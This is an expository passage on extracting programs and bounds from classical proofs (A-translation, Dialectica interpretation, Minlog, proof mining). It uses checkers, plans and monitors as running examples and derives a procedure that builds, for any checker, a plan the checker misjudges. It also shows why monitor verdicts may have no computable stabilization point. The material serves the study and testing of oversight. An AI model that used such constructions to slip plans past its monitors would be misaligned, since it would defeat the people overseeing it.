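Gödel and Gerhard Gentzen found the negative translation in the early 1930s. It replaces "A or B" with "not both not A and not B", and "there exists an x with A(x)" with "not every x fails to satisfy A(x)". It keeps "and", "implies" and "for all". *The Computational Content of Classical Arithmetic* (Avigad, 2009) reviews several variants. Whenever Peano arithmetic proves a statement, Heyting arithmetic proves its translation. But the translation turns an existence claim into a negation, and realizers of negations carry no information.

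Harvey Friedman's 1978 A-translation, which Albert Dragalin discovered independently, recovers the example. Let R(x, y) be a checkable property, and for a given x, let E be the statement "there exists a y with R(x, y)".

1. Suppose Peano arithmetic proves E.
2. By the negative translation, Heyting arithmetic proves (E → ⊥) → ⊥, where ⊥ stands for a falsehood.
3. Replace ⊥ with E throughout this proof, and every other basic formula P with "P or E". The proof remains valid. For example, the rule that anything follows from a falsehood becomes "E implies P or E", which is true.
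4. The statement E itself becomes "there exists a y such that R(x, y) or E", which is equivalent to E. The last line of the proof is therefore now (E → E) → E.
5. E → E is trivially true, so E follows, and the new proof doesn't use excluded middle.

*When Agda met Vampire* (2026) uses a similar trick to turn classical proofs into constructive ones that Agda can accept. Agda is a proof assistant, which is software for writing and checking proofs. The trick works there because the premises are Horn clauses, which are rules of the form "if these facts hold, then so does this one".

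As *Conservation theorems on semi-classical arithmetic* (2021) recalls, it follows that Peano arithmetic proves no statement of the form "for every x there exists a y with R(x, y)" that Heyting arithmetic can't prove. Avigad combines the A-translation with modified realizability to get an exact result about programs:

**If Peano arithmetic proves that for every x there exists a y with R(x, y), and R is primitive recursive, then there is a program F in System T such that R(x, F(x)) holds for every x. Heyting arithmetic, extended with functions of all finite types, proves that F is correct.**

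A property is primitive recursive if a program can check it using only loops whose length it can calculate before they start. One example is "plan p performs the forbidden operation within t steps". If a decidable property isn't primitive recursive, one can let y include the full record of the computation that confirms it, because checking such a record is primitive recursive.

A blind search through y = 0, 1, 2, ... would also succeed, since the theorem guarantees that a suitable y exists. The advantage of F is that its code shows how y depends on x. F also comes with a proof that it stops, from which one can in principle bound its running time, although the bound may be far too large to be useful.

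Different extraction methods can produce different examples from the same classical proof. In a case Avigad discusses, a and b both have the required property, and the proof uses a if some unrelated statement is true and b if it is false. The proof gives no reason to prefer either one, so two teams could extract different valid test inputs from the same theorem.

### Why extraction stops at "there exists an n such that for all m"

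The result requires that a program can check a proposed y. *Sequential algorithms and the computational content of classical proofs* (Powell, 2018) gives the standard example of what goes wrong when no program can check y. Restated for plans, the example is the theorem that for every plan p there exists an n such that, for all m, either p has performed the forbidden operation within n steps or it has not performed it within m steps.

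The classical proof lets n be the step at which p performs the operation, or 0 if p never does. This n bounds how long one has to watch p. Peano arithmetic proves the theorem, but no program can compute such a bound for every plan.

The A-translation fails here at step 4. With a "for all" after the "there exists", the translated claim is "there exists an n such that, for all m, R(n, m) or E", where E is now the claim that some n satisfies R(n, m) for all m. To conclude E from this, one has to know whether R(n, m) holds for every m, and no finite number of checks can show that it does. Without the "for all m", a single check is enough.

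*Conservation theorems on semi-classical arithmetic* also covers longer statements. If Peano arithmetic proves that for every x there is an n such that for all m some checkable property holds, then Heyting arithmetic with excluded middle for statements of the form "this search succeeds" proves it too. A program that could look up the correct answer to every halting question could therefore compute n, but real testers have no such program. This affects oversight claims such as "the monitor's verdict eventually stops changing", meaning that there is a step n after which the verdict is the same at every step m.

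### An endless log of two verdicts

Suppose a checker writes an endless log in which every entry is either "approve" or "refuse". At least one verdict must appear infinitely often, because if both appeared only finitely many times, the log would end. This is the infinite pigeonhole principle for two pigeonholes.

No program can determine from the log which verdict recurs forever. Suppose one could, and it reads a log that contains only approvals. It has to answer "approve" after some finite number of entries, say 1,000. It would then wrongly give the same answer for a log with 1,000 approvals followed by refusals forever. Knowing the code that generates the log doesn't help. That code could write "approve" while some program M is running and "refuse" once M has stopped, so a program that could always find the answer would solve the halting problem. *Classical Mathematics for a Constructive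 World* (2010) therefore states the principle with a weaker, classical form of "there exists", so that it can be used in constructive work.

A tester may need only the principle's consequence that, for every k, some verdict occurs k times. A program can check this for any finite stretch of the log, so we can extract a program that consults the log as an input. In one classical proof, either refusals recur forever or every entry after some position is an approval. In the first case, the first k refusals suffice. In the second, any k entries after that position suffice.

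Applying the two translations to this proof by hand gives the program below. The derivation does not come from the literature. The program can't determine which case holds, so it starts from the assumption that every entry is an approval and collects approvals until it has k in a row. It stores each refusal it reaches and starts a new row of approvals after it. It stops once it has k approvals in a row or k stored refusals. For example, with k = 5 and a log that starts with two approvals, one refusal and five approvals, the program stores the refusal at entry 3 and returns entries 4 to 8. In general, the program needs at most k² entries. For k = 5, the worst case is a log that keeps repeating four approvals and a refusal, which takes 25 entries.

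Finite counting gives a much better bound. If neither verdict occurs k times in a stretch of the log, the stretch has at most 2(k − 1) entries, so some verdict must occur k times within 2k − 1 entries. Nine entries suffice for k = 5, and eight may not, since there could be four of each. The extracted program is correct, but it discards approvals whenever it reaches a refusal, because the proof uses only approvals that come after the last refusal. A tester who wants a small sample size should therefore look for a better proof before extracting a program.

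Ariola, Downen and Herbelin (2026), in *Proving and Computing*, proved the full infinite principle classically in the proof assistant Rocq and derived a program from the proof. The program builds a sequence of approvals and a sequence of refusals side by side, and at least one of them supplies as many entries as requested. It uses an operator called callcc, which saves a point in a computation so the program can return to it later. The program can't be used to predict which verdict recurs forever, because it may go back and switch verdicts. Barbarossa and Powell (2025), in *On the algorithmic structure of Dialectica realisers*, connect programs from classical proofs with this kind of learning or backtracking.

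Operators like callcc also make the negative translation unnecessary. Around 1990, Timothy Griffin noticed that one of them can have the type "not not A implies A", a form of excluded middle. Jean-Louis Krivine's classical realizability builds on this idea. Its realizers run on an abstract machine with such operators, so a classical proof corresponds directly to a program. The limit on statements of the form "there exists an n such that for all m" remains, because the program may later withdraw the n it returns.

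### Program extraction in a proof assistant

These translations are tedious to do by hand for a long proof. Helmut Schwichtenberg's group in Munich developed the proof assistant Minlog in the 1990s to do them automatically. *Verified Program Extraction in Number Theory* (Wiesnet, 2025) uses Minlog to formalize basic results about whole numbers, including the fact that every number is a product of primes. A Minlog user has to supply a formal statement, a formal proof, and a choice of which parts of the statement carry data.

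Minlog has two versions of "there exists" for this choice. The computational version requires the program to return the object, while the non-computational version uses the object only to show that the program is correct, so no code may depend on it. "For all" has the same two versions. One of Wiesnet's lemmas derives the computational version of "some number below n has this property" from the non-computational version, provided the property is checkable. The extracted program searches upwards from 0, and the proof uses the unknown number only to show that the search will succeed.

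Given these inputs, Minlog first determines from the statement what type of object a realizer must be and what conditions it must satisfy. It then goes through the proof and assembles the program. Finally, it constructs a proof that the program meets the conditions. Another command exports the program to Haskell, an ordinary programming language, where it runs much faster.

One of the theorems is Bézout's identity, which states that the greatest common divisor of two numbers is a difference of multiples of them. For 6 and 10, the divisor is 2, which is 2 × 6 − 1 × 10. The extracted program returns the multipliers and, as the clause for "or" requires, a tag showing which multiple is larger. Wiesnet proved the theorem in two ways. The proof that followed Euclid's algorithm gave the textbook extended Euclidean algorithm. The proof that followed Stein's algorithm, which suits binary numbers,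 gave a new version that never uses negative numbers.

The way numbers are represented also affects a program's speed. Proofs are simplest when a number is written as zero followed by a string of "add one" operations, but then a million takes a million symbols. Wiesnet therefore also used binary numbers, which make the proofs longer and the programs faster. Even with binary numbers, speed depends on the algorithm. Euclid's algorithm took more than four minutes to find the greatest common divisor of two 5,000-digit numbers, while Stein's took less than a second for 10,000 digits. Wiesnet wrote both programs directly instead of extracting them from proofs, and then used Minlog to prove the one for Stein's algorithm correct.

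For classical proofs, Minlog offers a refined A-translation that Ulrich Berger, Wilfried Buchholz and Schwichtenberg published in 2002. It replaces ⊥ but no other basic formulas, and it requires the assumptions and conclusion to have suitable forms. Wiesnet (2026), in *On the Limits of Recursive Characterizations in the Refined A-Translation*, proves that no program can recognise every formula that has the properties the method needs. Minlog instead checks for simpler forms that guarantee these properties. These forms have been enough for the known case studies. Wiesnet lists ten groups of these studies, including the two-valued log (under the name "infinite tape") and the pigeonhole principle. Extracted programs aren't always easy to read. Powell mentions an early one, from a proof of Higman's lemma, a theorem about sequences of words, that took up 12 megabytes.

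Wiesnet's examples all come from mathematics, but a user could make the same choices for a theorem about oversight. Pérez-Acle's theorem, for example, is that for every sound verifier V there is a compliant plan q that V never certifies. The user would mark V and q as data and the assumption that V is sound as non-computational. The extracted program would then take V's code and return q without evidence that V is sound, since only the proof that q is harmless uses that assumption.

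If the tester wants the program to return only the plan d that contradicts its checker, the assumption that the checker always answers can be non-computational too. If the program should also report which mistake the checker makes, it has to run the checker on d. In System T it can do this only if the tester supplies a function that gives, for each plan, an upper bound on the number of steps the checker takes to answer.

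## Turning a proof by contradiction into answers to challenges

Applying realizability to the usual proof that no perfect checker exists yields little, because the theorem is a negation and realizers of negations carry no information. Negations do carry information in Gödel's Dialectica interpretation, named after the journal *Dialectica*, where he published it in 1958. It turns a proof of "not A" into a program that takes any attempt to establish A and returns a counterexample. The impossibility theorem then becomes a program that takes a checker and returns a test the checker fails.

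Gödel instead wanted to show that arithmetic is consistent. His translation would turn any proof of 0 = 1 in Peano arithmetic into a proof of 0 = 1 in System T, whose rules are much more elementary.

### Witnesses go forward and counterexamples come back

The interpretation gives every statement A the form

∃x ∀y A(x, y),

where a program can check A(x, y) for any particular x and y. Here x is the evidence that someone offers for the statement, and y is a challenge to that evidence. Both can be numbers or functions, and either can be missing. For "plan p violates the ban", x is a step by which p has performed the forbidden operation, and there is no y. For "plan p is safe", there is no x, and y is a step by which p might have performed it.

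The clause for implication does most of the work. If B has the form ∃u ∀v B(u, v), then "A implies B" becomes

∃U ∃Y ∀x ∀v [A(x, Y(x, v)) → B(U(x), v)].

The function U turns evidence for A into evidence for B. If v is a counterexample that defeats the evidence U(x), then the function Y gives a counterexample Y(x, v) that defeats the original evidence x.

Kohlenbach explains in *Gödel's functional interpretation and its use in current mathematics* why Gödel chose this formula. There are four ways to move the quantifiers of an implication to the front, and Gödel's order is ∀x ∃u ∀v ∃y. It lets u depend on x, and y depend on both x and v. With any of the other three orders, even some statements of the form "A implies A" have no computable functions for u and y.

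The statement "if p is safe, then p is safe" shows the difficulty. In Gödel's order, Y receives a step v by which p has violated the ban, and returns v. If y were chosen before v, it would have to be a bound on how long one must watch p, and no program can compute such a bound for every plan.

"Not A" means that A implies a falsehood. A falsehood needs no evidence, so U disappears and only the backward function remains, which takes any x and returns a y for which A(x, y) is false. Proving a second negation requires a counterexample to that function, and this counterexample is again evidence x. The evidence for "It is impossible that p never violates the ban" therefore already includes the number of a step by which p has violated it, and Markov's principle needs only a function that copies this number. In Kreisel's realizability, by contrast, a realizer of the same principle would decide which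 plans are safe.

As Kohlenbach recounts, a program can extract the functions from any proof in Heyting arithmetic, even if the proof also uses Markov's principle and the axiom of choice. For a classical proof, one applies the negative translation first. The size of the extracted functions grows at most linearly with the size of the proof, and the extraction time grows at most with the cube of the proof's size.

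### The halting reduction, run backwards

The following derivation applies the interpretation to the standard impossibility theorem. It does not come from the literature.

Let C be a checker that always answers. For any computation M, let P(M) be the plan that runs M and then performs the forbidden operation if M stops. The forward function turns C into a halting predictor. If C refuses P(M), the predictor says that M stops, and if C approves P(M), it says that M runs forever. The backward function takes a computation M that the predictor gets wrong and returns P(M), which C gets wrong.

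The self-referential M that turned the reduction into a generator works here too, because it does the opposite of what the predictor predicts. Passing this M through the backward function gives a plan on which C fails.

But if C refuses that plan, no finite run can show that the refusal was wrong, because a refusal is correct if the plan performs the forbidden operation at any step, however late. The Dialectica interpretation requires the evidence for such an existence claim to include the step. An *evidence-giving checker* therefore accompanies each refusal with a number s and the claim that the plan performs the operation within s steps.

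A perfect checker could meet the requirement to give evidence by running each refused plan until the violation occurred, though this would take more time. Any proof that no evidence-giving checker is perfect therefore also rules out a perfect checker that doesn't have to give evidence.

Anyone who claims that the checker always answers must also supply the bound that extraction in System T required. Here, the bound is a function k that maps each plan to a number of steps.

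1. From the checker's code, build the halting predictor. It predicts "runs forever" if the checker approves P(M), and "stops within s steps" if the checker refuses P(M) with the number s.
2. Build the computation M that runs this predictor on M itself. It stops if the prediction is "runs forever", and loops forever if the prediction is "stops within s steps".
3. Run the checker on P(M) for up to k(P(M)) steps.
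4. Return P(M) and a number of steps, as in the table.

| Checker's response to P(M) | What P(M) does | Number returned | How to confirm the failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves | M stops, and the plan performs the operation at step t | t | Run the plan for t steps and see the operation occur |
| Refuses, with the number s | M loops, and the plan never performs the operation | s | Run the plan for s steps and see that the operation does not occur |
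| No answer in time | Does not matter | k(P(M)) | Run the checker for that many steps |

In the first row, the tester finds t by running P(M) until the operation occurs. This run must end, because M only repeats a run of the checker that has already ended. In the second row, the plan is still running M after s steps, so the claimed violation has not occurred. The table covers every possible response, and each failure shows up in a finite run.

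Two simple checkers show both kinds of error. The first runs each plan for 1,000 steps, refuses it if the operation occurs, and otherwise approves it. P(M) is still running the checker at step 1,000, so the operation has not occurred and the checker approves the plan. The test returns P(M) and the later step at which the operation occurs. The second checker refuses every plan whose code contains the operation and predicts that the operation will occur within 10,000 steps. The code of P(M) contains the operation, so the checker refuses the plan, but after 10,000 steps P(M) is still looping and has not performed the operation.

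A cautious checker refuses plans it can't clear, and it would be unfair to count each of those refusals as a false claim, so the tester can allow a third verdict, "undecided". A checker that always answers in time and whose approvals and refusals are all correct must return "undecided" on P(M). If the tester makes M loop on that verdict, P(M) is harmless and the checker has failed to approve it. If the tester makes M stop instead, the checker has failed to refuse a violating plan, and running the plan will demonstrate the violation.

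### When two conclusions contradict each other

Longer proofs by contradiction often derive two incompatible conclusions from one assumption. *Quantitative Sub-Ballisticity of Self-Avoiding Walk on Z^d* (Arikök, Panagiotis and colleagues, 2026) used the Dialectica interpretation to get an explicit bound from such a proof. A self-avoiding walk is a path on a grid that never visits the same point twice. Hugo Duminil-Copin and Alan Hammond had proved that for every speed v > 0 there is some ε > 0 such that, for all large enough n, a random self-avoiding walk of n steps gets at least vn from its start with probability at most e^(−εn). Their proof gave no value for ε.

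It relied on a lemma about the random blocks that make up certain long walks, namely that these blocks have infinite average length. Suppose instead that the average is at most b. Then two things follow about the probability that a chain of blocks stays inside a certain cone:

- There is a positive number q(b) such that the probability is at least q(b) for every number of blocks n.
- For every δ > 0, there is a number of blocks N(b, δ) for which the probability is below δ.

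Each conclusion answers a challenge to the other. Setting δ = q(b) in the second conclusion gives a specific number of blocks, N(b, q(b)), at which the first conclusion must be false. So the average can't be at most b.

To get an explicit number from this argument, Arikök and colleagues tracked how much of the assumption each conclusion uses. Each needs only a reduced average, in which blocks longer than an explicit cut-off count as zero. If the reduced average with the larger of the two cut-offs were at most b, both conclusions would hold and contradict each other, so it must be greater than b. This cut-off grows about as fast as e^(e^(cb)), where c is a constant. From it they derived an explicit positive value for ε, which is extremely small because 1/ε is a tower of exponentials whose height grows with log(1/v).

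The interpretation determined how to state the two conclusions so that they fit together, but proving them took ordinary mathematics. An earlier version used a finite counterpart of the law of large numbers, and its cut-off was a tower of exponentials. Replacing that step with a more direct argument reduced the cut-off to the double exponential, just as a better proof improved the extracted result for the two-valued log.

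### The no-counterexample interpretation

For some existence claims, no general method can find the object that exists, even with the evidence. One is the earlier theorem that every plan p has an n such that, for all m, p has either performed the forbidden operation within n steps or not performed it within m steps.

Kreisel proposed a weaker task in the early 1950s. Suppose someone denies that there is an n for which R(n, m) holds for all m. They would need a function g for which R(n, g(n)) is false for every n. Kreisel's *no-counterexample interpretation* asks for a program that takes any function g and returns an n for which R(n, g(n)) is true. Kohlenbach explains in *Proof Interpretations* (1998) that the name comes from this n showing that g is not a counterexample. For statements of this form, applying the negative translation and then the Dialectica interpretation gives the same task.

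Kohlenbach gives a two-line program for the corresponding statement about Turing machines. The version for plans runs p for g(0) steps, then returns 0 if the forbidden operation hasn't occurred and g(0) if it has.

Suppose g(n) = n + 1,000, so a reviewer will look again 1,000 steps after any n the program returns. If a plan violates the ban at step 600, the program returns 1,000, and the plan has violated the ban by that step. If a plan violates the ban at step 5,000, the program returns 0, because the plan has not violated the ban by step 1,000. This answer meets the challenge, but it does not mean the reviewer can stop watching.

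### The release with the fewest errors

Suppose a developer publishes an endless series of releases, numbered from 0, and f(n) is the number of errors that release n makes on a fixed set of tests. Some release has the fewest errors, because a whole number can't keep falling forever. In symbols,

∃n ∀m f(n) ≤ f(m).

No program can find a release with the fewest errors for every series. Let f(n), the number of errors in release n, be 1 if some computation M is still running after n steps and 0 if it has stopped. A release with the fewest errors then has 0 errors if M ever stops and 1 if it doesn't, so a program that could always find one would solve the halting problem.

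Now let g be any challenge function. The program has to find a release n that is no worse than release g(n):

1. Start with n = 0.
2. Compare release n with release g(n).
3. If release g(n) has fewer errors, replace n with g(n) and go back to step 2.
4. Otherwise, return n.

Each replacement lowers the number of errors by at least 1, so there can be at most f(0) replacements. Suppose f(0) = 7 and the challenge is always the release ten later, so g(n) = n + 10.

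| Current release | Errors | Challenger | Errors | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 10 | 5 | Move to 10 |
| 10 | 5 | 20 | 2 | Move to 20 |
| 20 | 2 | 30 | 2 | Return 20 |

The program returns release 20 after two revisions. It would make all seven revisions only if the error count fell by one each time, and it would then end at release 70, with no errors. Release 13 may also have no errors, but the program never checked it because this g didn't require checking it.

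The answer is more useful if g(n) is the release with the fewest errors among the 1,000 that follow release n. The program then returns a release with no more errors than any of the next 1,000. Each revision moves forward by at most 1,000 releases, so with f(0) = 7 the program returns release 7,000 or an earlier one. This is a simple case of metastability, which replaces permanent stability with a long but finite stable stretch.

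Aschieri (2011), in *Interactive Learning Based Realizability and 1-Backtracking Games*, obtains the bound f(0) from a classical proof of the minimum principle. In the game, one player names a release and the other tries to name a better one. If the second player succeeds, the first can take back the move and choose again. Aschieri extracts a strategy for the first player that wins after taking back at most f(0) moves. An older method, due to Susumu Hayashi, goes through the numbers in order until it reaches a minimum. It gives no such bound because it uses only the truth of the theorem, not its proof. Thierry Coquand gave the example with g(n) = n + a, for a fixed distance a, and the program Aschieri extracts for it is the same loop.

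### Guesses that change when a counterexample arrives

The releases program treats "release n has the fewest errors" as a guess and keeps it until someone produces a better release. *Interactive Learning-Based Realizability for Heyting Arithmetic with EM1* (Aschieri and Berardi, 2010) extends this approach to every proof in Heyting arithmetic that uses excluded middle for statements of the form "this search succeeds". That principle has no ordinary realizer, but a computation that ends can use it only finitely many times and so needs only finite information about which searches succeed.

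The program therefore keeps a finite record of the successes it has found. When its computation depends on whether a search succeeds, it assumes that the search fails unless the record contains a success. If a conclusion based on that assumption turns out to be false, the error reveals a success missing from the record. The program adds it and computes again. For each search, it changes its answer at most once, from "fails" to "succeeds". Aschieri and Berardi prove that the program eventually stops adding to the record, and that its result is then correct. They compare its assumptions to scientific laws in Karl Popper's philosophy, which experiments can refute but never prove.

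Barbarossa and Powell use a small programming language to describe the programs that come from the Dialectica interpretation. Each command has a forward part, which changes the current state, and a backward part, which turns a challenge to the new state into a challenge to the old one. A forward run stores the intermediate states on a stack, and the backward run takes them off in reverse order. This resembles backpropagation, which trains neural networks by passing errors back through stored values. The halting test also goes forward from checker to predictor, and then back from the predictor's failure to the plan.

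The language also has a loop that repeats only while each round moves the state lower in an order that has no infinite descent. Barbarossa and Powell use this loop to derive a program for a general minimum principle. In the releases example, the error count provides the order.

A monitor could work in the same way, though this design does not come from the literature. Suppose a service can use any of 40 plans, and at least one of them never performs the forbidden operation, but no program can always tell which one. The monitor starts with the first plan. Whenever the current plan performs the operation, it records the violation and moves to the next plan. It moves at most 39 times and eventually stays with a plan that causes no further violations, although nobody can tell which move was the last.

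The monitor learns only from violations, and there could be 39 of them. This might be acceptable if an interpreter records the forbidden operation instead of carrying it out, or if the damage is small and reversible. If the operation deletes the only backups, even one violation is unacceptable. An operator should also treat the current choice as provisional, since the record only proves which plans are bad.

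### The cost of interpreting a proof this way

The interpretation needs a program that can check A(x, y) because a proof may use the same assumption twice. Suppose a proof applies "the checker is right about every plan" to two different plans. Working backwards then produces two possible counterexamples, y₁ and y₂, but Gödel's formula allows only one. The extracted program checks whether A(x, y₁) is false, returns y₁ if it is, and returns y₂ otherwise. It couldn't make this check for an ordinary refusal, which has no number s.

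A variant that Justus Diller and Werner Nahm published in 1974 avoids the check by returning a finite list that contains both candidates. A tester could often use such a list, because at least one entry is guaranteed to be a failure. But if nobody can check the entries, the tester won't know which of them are failures.

The inputs also become more complicated. In the releases example, the program takes the whole function g as an input, so a tester has to write the challenge as a program that always answers. Statements with more alternations of "for all" and "there exists" can require functions that take other functions as inputs. Proofs that make infinitely many arbitrary choices need more than System T, and Clifford Spector handled them in 1962 with a stronger form of recursion called bar recursion.

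Extracted programs can also be hard to understand. Aschieri (2010), in *Learning, Realizability and Games in Classical Arithmetic*, compares a program that nobody understands to a black box that always gives correct answers, and argues that nobody can analyse or improve such a program. In oversight, a reviewer may have to explain why a test is valid. The reviewer can defend the returned plan more easily when running it exposes the failure, because they then don't have to trust the extraction.

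Finally, the answer holds only against the challenge posed. In the releases example, if release 13 has no errors, changing the challenge from ten releases later to thirteen changes the answer from release 20 to release 13. A tester should therefore choose g to match the follow-up that will take place. If someone later produces a better release that g didn't cover, the program can treat it as another counterexample and continue from that release. The limit of f(0) still applies to all the revisions together, because each one lowers the error count. Release 20 has two errors, so at most two more revisions can follow, whoever poses the challenges, but in general no program can determine whether any will.

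## Extracting bounds from limits and averages with proof mining

The program for the releases example works because an error count is a whole number, which can't keep falling forever. But a risk score or an average can keep changing by smaller and smaller amounts. Theorems about such quantities often show that the value eventually settles down, without showing when. Proof mining uses tools from logic to extract bounds and algorithms from ordinary mathematical proofs, and it has handled many theorems of this kind.

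### From Kreisel's question to a research programme

In the 1950s Kreisel asked what a proof by restricted means tells us beyond the fact that the theorem is true. *Proof mining in metric fixed point theory and ergodic theory* (2009) traces proof mining back to this question. One of Kreisel's first examples was J. E. Littlewood's theorem about a standard estimate of how many primes there are up to n. The estimate is too high for every n that anyone has checked, but Littlewood proved that it switches between too high and too low infinitely often. Kohlenbach (2022) recounts in *Kreisel's 'shift of emphasis' and contemporary proof mining* how Kreisel explained why one can extract from that proof a bound on where the next switch occurs.

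Kreisel also advised ignoring the proofs of lemmas whose only quantifiers are "for all". Suppose a proof about a monitor uses the lemma that a certain subroutine never alters the log. The bound depends on the lemma being true, but not on its proof, so anyone extracting the bound can skip that proof.

Kreisel mainly had number theory and algebra in mind. Kohlenbach took up the idea in the late 1980s and applied it to analysis, the part of mathematics that deals with limits. An existence claim in analysis usually says that some time is late enough or some tolerance is small enough, and any later time or smaller tolerance then works too. *A Systematic Way of Analysing Proofs in Probability Theory* (Neri, Oliva and Pischke, 2026) puts the number of applications since then in the hundreds.

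### Settling for a bound

Suppose a proof shows that an alarm goes off by step 700 if some program M ever stops, and by step 40 if M never stops. No general method can tell which case holds, but the alarm goes off by step 700 either way. Using the larger number as the bound avoids the undecidable question. It also avoids the check that the Dialectica interpretation needs when a proof produces two possible counterexamples.

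This works directly for "the alarm has gone off by step n", which stays true as n grows. For "the alarm goes off at step n", 700 only limits the search, so a program still has to check the steps up to 700.

Proofs also involve functions, so logicians need a way to bound a function, which William Howard called majorization. A function f* majorizes f if, whenever a ≥ b, the value f*(a) is at least as large as both f(b) and f*(b). If a checker takes 5, 900 and 12 steps on the first three plans, the running maximum 5, 900, 900 majorizes those times. Because a larger input never gives a smaller bound, bounds for the steps of a proof combine into a bound for the whole proof.

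A logical metatheorem is a theorem about what one can extract from proofs. Leaving out technical conditions, those of proof mining have this form:

**If a certain formal system proves that for every x there is an n with a checkable property, then one can extract from the proof a computable function Φ such that, whenever x\* majorizes x, some n up to Φ(x\*) has the property.**

The bound depends on x only through x*. If x is a monitor's log with values between 0 and 1, the bound may depend on that range but not on the values themselves. A metatheorem shows in advance that a bound is available and what it can depend on.

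Someone still has to find the bound. *Proof Theory* (2017) points out that mathematicians don't write their proofs in formal systems, so anyone applying these methods must choose how to model the proof and needs to understand both the logic and the mathematics. Once they have found the bound, they can usually prove it without using the logic.

### A falling value with no computable rate

The obvious bound to seek from a convergence theorem is a rate, which gives, for each tolerance, a time after which the value never again moves by more than that tolerance. Even for simple sequences, a program may not be able to compute one. Ernst Specker published the first example of such a sequence in 1949, and it is easy to restate for plans.

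A monitor numbers all possible plans 1, 2, 3 and so on, and gives plan i the weight 1/2^i, so the weights add up to 1. At step n, it runs each of the first n plans for n steps and reports 1 minus the total weight of the plans it has caught performing the forbidden operation. The reported value never rises or goes below 0, so it has a limit.

Suppose a program could compute, for any tolerance, a step after which the value falls by less than that tolerance in total. To find out whether plan 10 is safe, we compute the step N for a tolerance of 1/1,024, the weight of plan 10. If the monitor has not caught plan 10 by step N, it never will, because catching it later would lower the value by at least 1/1,024. The same method would give a perfect checker for every plan, which is impossible.

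The obstacle is that the limit of the plan monitor's value is unknown, so nobody can tell how much further the value will fall. Slow convergence alone would not prevent us from finding a rate. *Local stability of ergodic averages* (Avigad, Gerhardy and Towsner, 2007) points out that if a computable sequence of fractions falls steadily to 0, one can get a rate by running through the sequence until a value drops below the tolerance. This may take a very long time, but it works because the limit is known.

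### One stable window among the first ten

Metastability replaces the missing rate of convergence with a finite stable stretch that a program can find. Convergence means that for every tolerance there is a time after which the value stays within the tolerance. Metastability means that for every tolerance and every function K chosen in advance, there is an n such that the value stays within the tolerance from time n to time K(n). This is Kreisel's no-counterexample interpretation of convergence, with K as the attempted counterexample, and in classical logic it is equivalent to convergence. According to Kohlenbach, Kreisel analysed bounded monotone sequences in this way in the 1950s. Terence Tao later rediscovered the idea, with the same example, and introduced the name metastability.

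Suppose a monitor's running value, such as the lowest safety score seen so far, never rises and stays between 0 and 1. A reviewer wants a window of 1,000 observations during which the value falls by at most 0.1.

1. Divide the first 10,000 observations into ten windows of 1,000.
2. The value never rises, so the drops inside the ten windows add up to at most the total drop from observation 1 to observation 10,000. That is at most 1.
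3. If all ten windows were unstable, each would contain a drop of more than 0.1, and the drops would add up to more than 1.
4. So at least one of the ten windows is stable, and it ends by observation 10,000.

Nine windows would not be enough, because the value could fall by 0.11 in each and still be at 0.01. A tolerance of ε requires 1/ε windows, rounded up.

The result does not guarantee that any particular later window will be stable. The value could stay at 1 for 50,000 observations, so that the reviewer sees fifty stable windows in a row, and then fall to 0 on the next observation, which is the largest drop possible.

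By the same addition, at most nine windows in the entire endless run can be unstable, so at least 991 of the first 1,000 are stable. But nobody can tell in general whether the last unstable window has passed. For the plan monitor, a program that could always identify that window, whatever the tolerance, would again solve the halting problem. A reviewer who needs the value to hold during a planned deployment therefore can't rely on a stable window from before it.

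The bound also depends on the length of the windows, because it comes from applying K ten times, starting from 1. If the reviewer wants stability from observation n to observation 2n, the windows run from 1 to 2, from 2 to 4 and so on, and the tenth ends at observation 1,024. If each window must run from n to 2^n, the first four end at 2, 4, 16 and 65,536, and the fifth ends at a number with 19,729 digits.

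### Information that gives a full rate

Sometimes one extra fact, such as the value of the limit, is enough to get a full rate. Kohlenbach's slides *Proof Mining in Nonconvex Optimization* identify another common case, in which a procedure repeatedly adjusts a point. One can usually extract a full rate at which the size of the adjustments goes to 0, even when the point itself never settles at a solution. However, small adjustments can still add up to a large change. If the nth adjustment moves a score by 1/n, every adjustment after the thousandth is below 0.001, yet together they can move the score arbitrarily far.

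A reviewer might also have a score F that measures how far a system falls short of a requirement, with 0 meaning full compliance. A low score is reassuring if it implies that a fully compliant system is nearby. A *modulus of regularity* is a function that gives how low the score must be to guarantee a fully compliant system within a given distance. With such a modulus, one can turn approximate solutions into convergence rates for many algorithms. But *On the Computational Content of Moduli of Regularity and their Logical Strength* (Kohlenbach, 2026) explains that one usually can't hope to compute the modulus, even for well-behaved functions of a single number between 0 and 1.

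The following example, which does not come from the literature, uses the Goldbach plan g to show why. The risk score r of g is 0 if g never opens the safe and 1/2^k if it first does so at step k. Suppose a system has one setting x between 0 and 1, and its shortfall F(x) is the smaller of x and 1 − x + r. The setting 0 complies fully, while the setting 1 has a shortfall of r and so complies only if g is safe.

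Suppose we knew a threshold 1/2^k such that every setting with a shortfall below it lies within 0.5 of a compliant setting. If r were positive but below the threshold, the only compliant setting would be 0, yet the setting 1 would have to lie within 0.5 of it, which is impossible. So either r is 0 or g opens the safe by step k. Running g for k steps would therefore settle Goldbach's conjecture, and the same method would work for any other plan. A reviewer can compute the shortfall to any accuracy and still not know whether a tiny shortfall means that a compliant setting is nearby.

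### Averages

A running average can rise as well as fall, so adding up the drops doesn't work directly. Avigad and colleagues studied the mean ergodic theorem, which covers averages over the successive states of a system that changes by a fixed rule. In the main application, the rule preserves probability, meaning the chance of finding the system in any given region of states stays the same over time. The theorem states that the averages converge, but in general no program can compute a rate of convergence.

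Their bound on a stable stretch comes from a quantity in the proof that only rises and has a known upper limit. Each time a proposed stretch turns out to be unstable, that quantity has risen by at least a fixed amount, so only a limited number of proposals can fail. This is the same stable-window argument, applied to a quantity the reviewer never measures.

The bounds are much larger than 10,000. Let ρ be the size of the measured quantity divided by the tolerance, so a size of 1 and a tolerance of 0.1 give ρ = 10. For stretches from n to 2n and a rule that preserves distances, the bound is 2^(cρ² log ρ), where c is a constant. If c were 1 and the logarithm had base 2, the bound for ρ = 10 would be 10^100. When the length of the stretch grows exponentially with n, the bound is a tower of exponentials whose height is proportional to ρ².

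Avigad and colleagues also found that the only extra information needed to compute a full rate is the size of the limit, a single number. If the system is ergodic, meaning that it can't get stuck in one part of its states, this number follows from the average over all the states, so the rate is computable. Someone who can draw independent samples doesn't need these results, since the 3/n rule already gives a usable sample size.

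### Windows that work for most runs

Many theorems about random processes hold almost surely, which means with probability 1. A single run can't confirm or refute such a claim. Neri and colleagues start from an equivalent definition of almost sure convergence: for every tolerance ε > 0 and every λ > 0, there is a time N after which the process stays within ε of its limit forever with probability above 1 − λ. A function that computes N from ε and λ is called a rate of almost sure convergence.

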